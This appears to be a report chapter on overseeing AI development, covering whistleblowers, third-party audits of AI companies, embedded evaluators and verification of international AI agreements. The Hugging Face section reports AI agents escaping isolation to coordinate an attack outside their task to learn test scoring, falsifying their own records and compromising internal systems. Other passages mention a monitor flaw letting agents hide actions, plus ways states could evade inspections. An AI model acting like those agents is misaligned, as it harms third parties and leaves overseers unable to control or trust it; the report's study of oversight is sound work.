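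False tips are more common, and they can do harm before anyone disproves them. A competitor could falsely accuse a Malaysian cloud company and halt its shipments for months. The Senate text requires anyone seeking an award to make a statement under penalty of perjury, removes protection from people who knowingly lie, and lets BIS ban people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible. A malicious rival who stays anonymous and doesn't seek an award avoids nearly all of these rules. BIS should therefore confirm a tip with a second source before it warns sellers about the accused company.

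Sources face the greatest danger in China, where much of the missing information is. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, and the most serious espionage offences can carry the death penalty. A Chinese court could treat a technician in Shanghai as a spy for sending BIS the serial numbers of a rack of B300s, even if he thought he was reporting smugglers. If only four people had access to the rack, he could be identified even if he used secure software to send the message. Sudden wealth could also give him away. The Senate text also allows BIS to share identifying information with foreign law enforcement under whatever assurances the Secretary finds appropriate. That may be acceptable for Singapore, but a witness elsewhere can't judge the assurances beforehand.

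Adults can arguably decide for themselves which risks to take, but only if they know what the risks are. BIS could state plainly on its website that it can't protect anyone in China. It could also accept anonymous reports without pressing for a name, and let a lawyer hold an award until the witness has left the country.

Asking a particular person to spy differs from protecting one who comes forward. A technician who volunteers chooses when to report and what to hand over. If an American officer then asks him to stay in his job and copy next month's delivery records, the officer is directing him and shares responsibility for what happens. The definition of original information roughly follows this distinction, because it excludes whatever a person provides at an official's request. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, since a public offer of $30 million is itself a kind of invitation. Supporters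 of recruitment can answer that volunteers are too rare where the secrets matter most. If a government accepts that argument, an intelligence service that can train a source and get him out should do the work, rather than a website run by an export agency. Recruitment would also cast suspicion on honest Chinese employees of foreign companies and on people of Chinese descent in American ones. China has paid its own citizens for tips about foreign spies under national rules since 2022.

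Employees also have obligations to their colleagues and employer. A company can't work if people copy every awkward email, and a large fine may lead to layoffs of workers who did nothing wrong. These obligations are a good reason to raise a doubt internally first, and most people seem to do so. According to IAPS, three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in the 2021 fiscal year had tried internal channels before they went to the agency. But the same obligations do little to justify silence when managers are part of the scheme or have already heard the complaint and done nothing. An employee owes the company confidentiality about its lawful business, but nobody can reasonably expect that duty to include helping to hide a crime.

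## Outside auditors inside AI companies

An employee can report only what she happens to see at work, and she may lose her job for reporting it. A third-party auditor is an independent body that checks a company's claims against evidence and reports the result. It can ask for records systematically and read trade secrets without publishing them, but it usually needs the company's permission to come in. In 2026 the leading AI developers began to let outsiders in, on terms the developers largely wrote themselves.

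### The steps of an audit

Suppose a developer with 50,000 H100s claims that it disclosed every large training run of the past quarter. To make the *claim* precise enough to test, the auditor first asks what "large" means. The two agree on 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. This gives the auditor a *standard*, a rule to compare the company's conduct with. In other audits the standard may be a law or the company's own safety policy.

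Next the auditor requests *evidence*, such as a list of the chips, logs of the jobs that ran on them, electricity bills, and interviews with the engineers who schedule the work. The main *test* is to subtract the recorded chip-hours from the total available. Over 91 days, 50,000 chips provide 109.2 million chip-hours. If logged jobs account for 98 million of these, and idle time and repairs for another 6 million, then 5.2 million are missing, or just under 5 percent. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips could have performed about 7.4 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers in those hours, which is below the threshold, or about 1.5 × 10^25 on 8-bit numbers, which is above it. The auditor can't accept the claim yet and has to ask what the chips were doing during the missing hours.

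This kind of check is called *compute accounting*. It fails if the list of chips is incomplete, because a developer can leave 10,000 chips off the list and still account for every hour on the rest. The auditor therefore needs to compare the list with sellers' delivery records and with electricity bills.

The auditor then gives an *opinion* on whether the evidence supports the claim, and states how confident it is and what it didn't test. If a company refuses a request, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the auditor assume the worst unless the company can justify the refusal, as standards for financial audits already allow. (Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, or AVERI, which promotes such audits.) *Publication* comes last. The board and perhaps a regulator get the full report, while the public may get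 a summary without the trade secrets.

A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations "conducted on frontier models" to confirm or add evidence to safety claims. An evaluator may correctly find that a model is poor at cyberattacks without learning that the developer's staff already use a better one.

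Consultants may look at the same records as auditors, but they work to improve the client's position, and the client decides what happens to their advice. The roles can overlap when advisers also check a client's findings. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings and help it identify improvements, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. This is a sensible way to fix a problem quickly, but a firm that recommended a safeguard has some incentive to conclude later that it works.

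### What each level of access can support

An outsider with only public documents can find contradictions in them. With an account on the developer's service, the outsider can also test the model. Neither kind of access reveals much about how the developer uses its chips or which models its staff use.

Auditors can learn more from internal documents and interviews. METR, an American non-profit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI models, reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of its internal review, and Anthropic staff answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR could then judge whether the evidence, including unpublished evidence, supported the report's argument. But when a company selects the documents, an auditor can't easily tell what it left out.

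Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much an auditor can conclude without relying on the company's word. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | Computing use and internal models | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Models through a programming interface, company statements, a few internal papers | Auditor takes the company's word | Finds basic failures in a model's safeguards |
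| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, staff interviews | Finds gaps between policy and practice in the sampled areas, but can miss a secret training run | Finds basic failures in security controls |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, continuous monitoring, any member of staff | Finds large undisclosed runs | Checks all important protections directly |
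| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice visits | Finds even fairly small hidden runs | Detects deliberate deception, except by wholly new methods |

An auditor needs at least AAL-3 on this scale to answer the question about the 5.2 million missing hours with much confidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 was infeasible. They guessed that with early investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. For the near term, they recommended AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 for the most advanced.

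Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits. That is a reason for caution about the paper's view of how many audits are needed. It is less of a reason to doubt the limits in the table, because admitting that a million-dollar audit can miss a secret training run is unlikely to attract business.

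Companies worry about giving outsiders this much access. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company takeovers, in which a separate team reads a rival's secrets in a closed room and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises and computers. A more ambitious method is to run an outsider's test inside protected hardware, which hides the test from the developer and the model from the tester. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems.

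Audit findings also go out of date, because a developer can change a model or its safeguards within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They propose reviewing matters that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year, and monitoring the running systems continuously.

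### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risks, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings and the conditions of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood did the work. They took no fee, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything.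 Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI planned a two-day visit at the end of July. It first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and reasoning, and some of the messages. The investigators asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts and the full set of messages, but the messages arrived only late on the last day. They told OpenAI in their first report that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

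During a second visit in early August, the investigators tested how complete the material was. They took 15 random messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then invited them back for two more days in mid-August and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection.

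METR concludes that its final collection covers the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. The sample supports this fairly well. If missing agents had sent 4.7 percent of the messages, a random sample of 100 would contain at most one untraceable message only about 5 percent of the time. But the investigators took the sample from messages that OpenAI had extracted, so it doesn't cover communication in other places, which they believe was a small share of the total.

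The extra visits changed the findings, because the investigators didn't learn until the third that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records. They found this in about 7 percent of the transcripts, always as small and obvious tests, and couldn't rule out subtler cases. Auditors normally worry that managers have altered the logs, but in this case the systems under investigation had altered them, and the company may not have known.

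The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, and that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

The three investigators had far too much material to read, as most transcripts were extremely long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, which came to well over a thousand pages. GPT-5.6 Sol came from the audited company and was one of the two models under investigation. The analysis agents made mistakes that took some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents lied, but it isn't confident that it would have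 noticed. The investigators also ran 12 searches for particular kinds of behaviour, but had no time to read and use much of what several of them produced. METR says an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

The team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or question the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. The agreed scope excluded some important subjects. OpenAI had said publicly that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May and went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The team didn't examine either matter, or assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes.

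The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had wanted a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, to establish what had caused such behaviour in training and whether the fixes would work. Its six-day investigation was closer to the shorter fact-finding exercise it had suggested as a first step.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text except a broad description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than 100. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. OpenAI released its own account the same day, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports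 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR hadn't seen that account in advance and didn't check it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for independent scrutiny. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. The criticism is fair about the investigation's scope. But OpenAI gave the investigators far more evidence when they showed that they were missing most of it, and it let them describe the remaining gaps, so readers can see fairly precisely how much the findings cover.

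### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that developers admit such evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September. The evaluators would have about as much access as an employee, so they could watch training and ask staff about decisions as they make them. The Hugging Face investigators, by comparison, arrived more than two weeks after the attack.

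Publication soon became the main difficulty. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Ideas included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

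Ten days later Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed.

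Although model design is excluded, an auditor can still do compute accounting, because chip-hours are enough for a rough total. But METR can't check how customers use Claude, because customer data is also excluded.

METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier answer narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval before publishing. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of the parts on misaligned models and automated research.

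Anthropic had named a different organisation, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic already ran a joint business group with Accenture under a partnership from December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard, though this doesn't show that its findings will be wrong.

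OpenAI had tried a small version of embedding before anyone promised it in public. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI computers that never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. The terms were stricter than those for the Hugging Face investigation, which took place in the same weeks, because the researchers couldn't say where OpenAI had removed something. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR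 and Redwood hadn't verified this.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Six people from Apollo were to spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports and list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

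Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. This protects OpenAI from rumors, but interviews are most useful when an employee contradicts the official account, which is when OpenAI is least likely to confirm what they said. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can at least report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi approves of the four choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

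Staff also need to feel free to talk to outside auditors. Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. One of the three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. If so, an evaluator at OpenAI will hear less from staff, even if its contract grants broad access.

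Anthropic compares METR's position with that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks get whole teams, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also have legal authority, and a bank can't decline to renew their contract. METR can concentrate on the largest risks and ask for more people, but for now its reviews will cover selected parts of the company.

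### What the law requires

None of these arrangements exists because a law requires it. The White House accord of September 2026, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed, is voluntary. It encourages a company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and lets the company choose which one. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also loose enough that a company could arguably satisfy it with a few weeks of model tests that reveal nothing about its computing use.

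Under Illinois's SB 315, annual audits begin in 2028. Anthropic backed the bill, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as a company's rules for approving releases. Unless the auditor can check past logs, it is less suited to internal models, because a developer could train one, use it for months and retire it between audits. If developers hire and pay their own auditors, as companies do for their accounts, much of the audits' value will also depend on whether a regulator can reject the auditor and read the full report.

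California's legislators considered a similar duty in 2025. A draft of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Two other Californian bills took different approaches. One of them, SB 813, would in its 2025 form have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could have chosen whether to seek certification and from which approved body. Those that did would have had to give the access required under the certifier's rules, and would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The approved bodies would have reported each year to the attorney general and the legislature. This scheme would have given developers a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the most lenient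 certifier.

The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have let people report auditors' misconduct to that agency. The bill did not specify who pays for audits or require developers to open their records, so it would be useful mainly alongside a law that does.

The voluntary European code of practice requires outside evaluation but not a full audit. Developers of the most powerful models must have qualified independent evaluators test those models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The developer appoints the evaluators and must give them enough access and time. The developer can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The evaluators' reports go to the European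 Commission's AI Office with the developer's own report, as far as confidentiality allows, and the public may see only a summary. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a law requiring every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also wants mandatory outside testing for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models.

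### Who chooses and who pays

Companies have chosen and paid their financial auditors for more than a century, which provides a long record of how well this works. The best-known failure involved Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After the collapse, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

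Research on whether fees influence auditors has given mixed results. In 2002 Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies paying their auditors more for other services showed more signs of manipulated earnings. The same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between such fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail. A company's ability to choose its auditor also seems to matter. Clive Lennox concluded in 2000 that British companies successfully shopped for favourable opinions, because they would have received more unfavourable ones if they had made the opposite decisions about changing auditors. All three studies compare companies that differ in many ways, so none can prove that fees or the ability to choose an auditor changed the auditor's judgement.

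A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence, though it concerned pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors hired by factories routinely recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

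There are reasonable arguments for letting developers choose and pay their auditors. An auditor that approves everything soon loses its credibility, and auditors do sometimes leave rich clients, as Ernst & Young left Supermicro. Developers also know which outsiders understand their systems. If a government chose and paid the auditor, a minister could put pressure on it or hire people without the necessary technical knowledge. Someone also has to pay for the audits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was partly "as always" money, and that auditing needs a viable business model.

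An auditor that refuses payment still has a weaker version of the problem that Andersen had with Enron, because it can lose its access. METR takes no fees for such assessments, but it acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. During the Hugging Face investigation, its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but not their main conclusions.

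Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for auditors when the stakes are higher. For AAL-2, they want auditors to have several sources of income and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. For AAL-3, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. They also want a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. A levy on all large developers could pay for the audits, and that body could assign the auditors, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

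A body that assigns auditors needs a reasonable number to choose from. METR has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on a pilot assessment at both of them and at Google and Meta. If developers now insist that an evaluator work for only one of them at a time, the assigning body would have very few experienced groups left, and no evaluator could compare what different developers tell it.

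## Inspections between states that do not trust each other

The American and Chinese governments would put little trust in each other's auditors. If they agreed to limit or announce their largest AI training runs, each would want to check the other through its own people or an international body it trusted. No such agreement exists, but researchers have described in some detail how the checks could work, mostly by adapting methods from nuclear and chemical arms control.

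### What a state can do that a company cannot

A company that hides servers has to deceive its power supplier, its bank, the customs service and its own staff, but a government can give orders to all of them. It can tell the grid operator to report less electricity, have customs officers change an entry, and make it a crime for an engineer to talk to foreigners. Comparing the Bangkok startup's servers with its electricity use was a good test because the startup didn't control the power company. Under a treaty, records that look independent may all come from one ministry. Inspectors therefore have to rely more on evidence that the host can't alter, such as foreign manufacturers' sales records, satellite images and their own measurements. If the host makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, those chips have no foreign sales records.

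Enforcement is weaker too. BIS can cut off a company's supplies, but a state can refuse an inspection. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear materials, demanded access to two North Korean sites after laboratory results contradicted the country's declaration. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was a strong warning, but it didn't show what was at the sites.

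A government can order every data-centre operator in the country to admit inspectors, which no contract could do. It will hesitate to do so because it normally has to accept at home whatever it demands abroad. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive checks.

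### Inspecting a declared data centre

A declared site is a facility whose owner has reported its existence and contents to the checking body. Suppose a treaty allows training runs above 10^25 operations only if the state announces them first, and China declares a data centre with 2,500 servers holding 20,000 chips, each about as powerful as an H100.

The declaration gives the location and floor plan, the type and identifier of every chip, the power supply, the network connections and a general description of the work. The inspecting side compares this with other evidence before sending inspectors. At ten kilowatts each, the servers should draw 25 megawatts, or about 30 with cooling, so the declaring state would need to explain a substation built for 90 megawatts.

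The inspectors pick servers at random from the declared list and read the chips' identifiers, ideally through a signed reply. The sampling formula for end-use checks also applies here, so 60 good checks would probably expose a 5 percent shortfall. But checking the list can reveal only missing chips. A state that wants to break a limit on computing power is more likely to have extra ones, so the inspectors also have to walk through every room and follow the power and network cables.

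The host may suspect that the inspectors' reading device copies data, while the inspectors may suspect that one supplied by the host gives false readings. A remedy from arms control is for one side to supply several identical devices. The other side picks one at random for the inspection and takes some of the others apart at home.

Next, the inspectors have to make sure that the chips stay where they are. The IAEA puts numbered seals on containers of nuclear material so that its inspectors can see whether anyone has opened them. Inspectors could seal server racks in the same way and point cameras at the doors. But technicians would often have to break the seals to replace faulty chips. When Meta trained a large model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the work roughly four times a day. A large site might therefore need inspectors who stay there and watch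 repairs. American inspectors did something similar from 1988, when they lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked any departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile.

The inspectors then need to know what the chips have been doing. Over 91 days, the 20,000 chips provide about 43.7 million chip-hours. A run of 10^25 operations would need about 7 million of those, or 16 percent, at 40 percent utilisation. If the chips did 8-bit work at the same utilisation, the run would need only 8 percent. The inspectors therefore have to account for more than 92 percent of the chip-hours before they can rule out a hidden run of that size.

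Inspectors can test the work records by repeating small parts of the work. During training, the operator regularly saves the state of the model and gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved state, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The inspectors choose a stretch of the record at random, start from the saved state and run the declared program on the declared data. The result should match the next saved state, apart from tiny numerical differences. If 16 percent of equally long stretches were false, 20 random re-runs would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one false stretch. The host could also record real work but exaggerate how long it took, and use the spare time for something else. A re-run can catch this because it shows how fast the job runs.

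Neither side will want to hand its code and data to the other, so the re-runs would have to take place in a data centre that both trust not to leak them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "a tall order".

The inspectors' report should contain as little as possible beyond the result. For each declared fact, the inspectors would write whether the evidence matched, did not match, or left the question unresolved, and they would list every refusal. Both governments would get the same text on the same day. The treaty also has to settle in advance who decides whether a mismatch is a violation, because the inspected state will usually offer an innocent explanation, which will sometimes be true.

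### Managed access

Chemical weapons inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades, because a factory can make pesticides and the ingredients of nerve agents with much the same equipment, and chemical companies have valuable secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore provides for managed access, a set of rules that lets inspectors confirm one fact while the host protects other secrets. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict the analysis of a sample to whether certain listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors don't learn its full composition. It can also let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of opening all of them. If the host blocks access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

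Nuclear inspectors have used the same idea. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, the host country could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The treaty provided for 18 inspections a year (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). It worked for about a decade, but only while both governments were willing to take part. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

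Covers would work well for counting chips, because the host could hide the network layout and the customers' names while leaving the identifiers readable. They would not work well for checking what the chips do, because the chemical weapons rules let the host switch off computers, and inspectors of a data centre need to examine the computers themselves. A data-centre treaty would need to define a narrow test instead, such as re-running a computation and reporting only whether two fingerprints match.

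Narrowing the test leaves some doubt about whether a state is complying. *Proving the Negative* argues that opponents of the agreement at home can use this doubt to demand more inspections, and that each added measure of assurance may expose something valuable. Better AI analysis would worsen this trade-off because it helps inspectors infer secrets from harmless-looking data as well as detect violations. A treaty that only required states to announce large runs would need less access than one that capped them, because neither side would have to stop. But War on the Rocks adds that a country expecting a decisive lead would have little reason even to warn its rival.

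### Challenge inspections

Inspections of declared sites can miss what a state has not declared. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a research centre where the IAEA regularly inspected declared material. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with undeclared activity through challenge inspections, in which one member state demands a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another.

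A state tells the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, which site concerns it and why. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands in the country, and it has no right to refuse. The organisation's executive council can stop an abusive request, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters vote. The host can bargain over where the site's boundary runs and what the inspectors may see, but it must let them inside within 108 hours of their landing. Notice and bargaining can therefore take about five days. During the bargaining, the team can secure the site by watching the exits and checking vehicles that leave.

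A five-day delay matters more for chips than for chemicals, because a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about three days. It could finish a job during the bargaining over access and then wipe its storage. A crew could also load many of the servers onto lorries before the inspectors reached the exits. A data-centre treaty would need access within hours, or evidence that remains after the job ends.

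As of 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of one may have deterred cheating, but nobody knows whether the procedure would work against a powerful country determined to delay it. A government may also avoid requesting an inspection because a failed challenge would embarrass it, or because its rival might respond with a challenge of its own.

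### How data centres differ from missiles

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and one hidden missile would have mattered. The world has millions of AI chips, and one person can carry several. But losing track of 50 chips hardly changes what a state can train, so inspectors only need to notice when thousands are unaccounted for, which is much easier than keeping an exact count.

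Civilian use makes data centres harder to inspect than ballistic missiles. A data centre may serve hospitals, banks and foreign companies at the same time, none of which agreed to an inspection, and inspectors who shut down the wrong rack could cause real harm. A data centre can also switch from permitted to forbidden work in minutes without moving any equipment, so passing an inspection is little evidence of compliance a few days later.

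Nuclear inspectors can swab a wall and find microscopic particles of uranium years after the equipment has gone, but chips leave no comparable trace in an empty room. However, inspectors can repeat part of the declared computing work and compare the results, which they cannot do with a chemical plant's past output.

### What the main proposals recommend

Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods. A state can use the first five without the suspected state's permission. The next three require that permission, and the last two require an agreement on how companies build chips. They also name ways a state might evade each method.

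| Method | Possible evasion |
|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake |
| Whistleblowers | Keep the staff small and closely guarded |
| Energy monitoring | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Make chips at home or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |
| Data-centre inspections | Hide machines or falsify logs |
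| Chip-factory inspections | Hide production capacity |
| Inspections of AI developers | Hide code, or move the work to an organisation not registered as a developer |
| Chip location tracking | Alter the hardware or fake the location |
| Reports by the chip on forbidden use | Alter the chip's built-in software or spread the training over many sites |

The closest precedent they found for reports by the chip is a range of Nvidia graphics cards that slowed down when they detected that they were being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. This example is more discouraging than they suggest. Within weeks of the first card's release in 2021, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit in a test version of its software, and miners later found ways around it with far fewer resources than a state would have.

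Scher and Thiergart expect less from searching for secret data centres and would track chips from the factory onwards. They reason that few factories can make AI chips, while better methods of distributed training may soon let many small sites work as one large one. This argument is persuasive for chips made by TSMC. Tracking chips that China makes itself would require inspections of Chinese factories. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could at least estimate an upper limit on a factory's output from its floor area and number of lithography machines.

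The two also rated how ready the methods were in November 2024. They thought most needed years of further research, but that physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in, and the two expected whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Engineers would probably need less than two years to design and test a secure processor that monitors an existing chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Delay-based location checks would need chips that protect their secret keys better. They judged it difficult to recognise forbidden training from power use alone when a state is trying to disguise it.

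One method that researchers consider promising is to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would not need to read any code. The chips could still serve a finished model to the public, because text answers are tiny, but training across groups would be far too slow to be practical. A model with 100 billion parameters produces about 200 billion bytes of corrections each time the groups compare results. Sending those over a link of 1 million bytes per second would take more than two days, while ordinary training exchanges results every few seconds. Researchers are finding ways to exchange much less data, so the limit on connection speed might have to be lowered over time. A single group could also train a model by itself. At 40 percent utilisation, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in about 230 days,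 though 10^25 would take more than six years.

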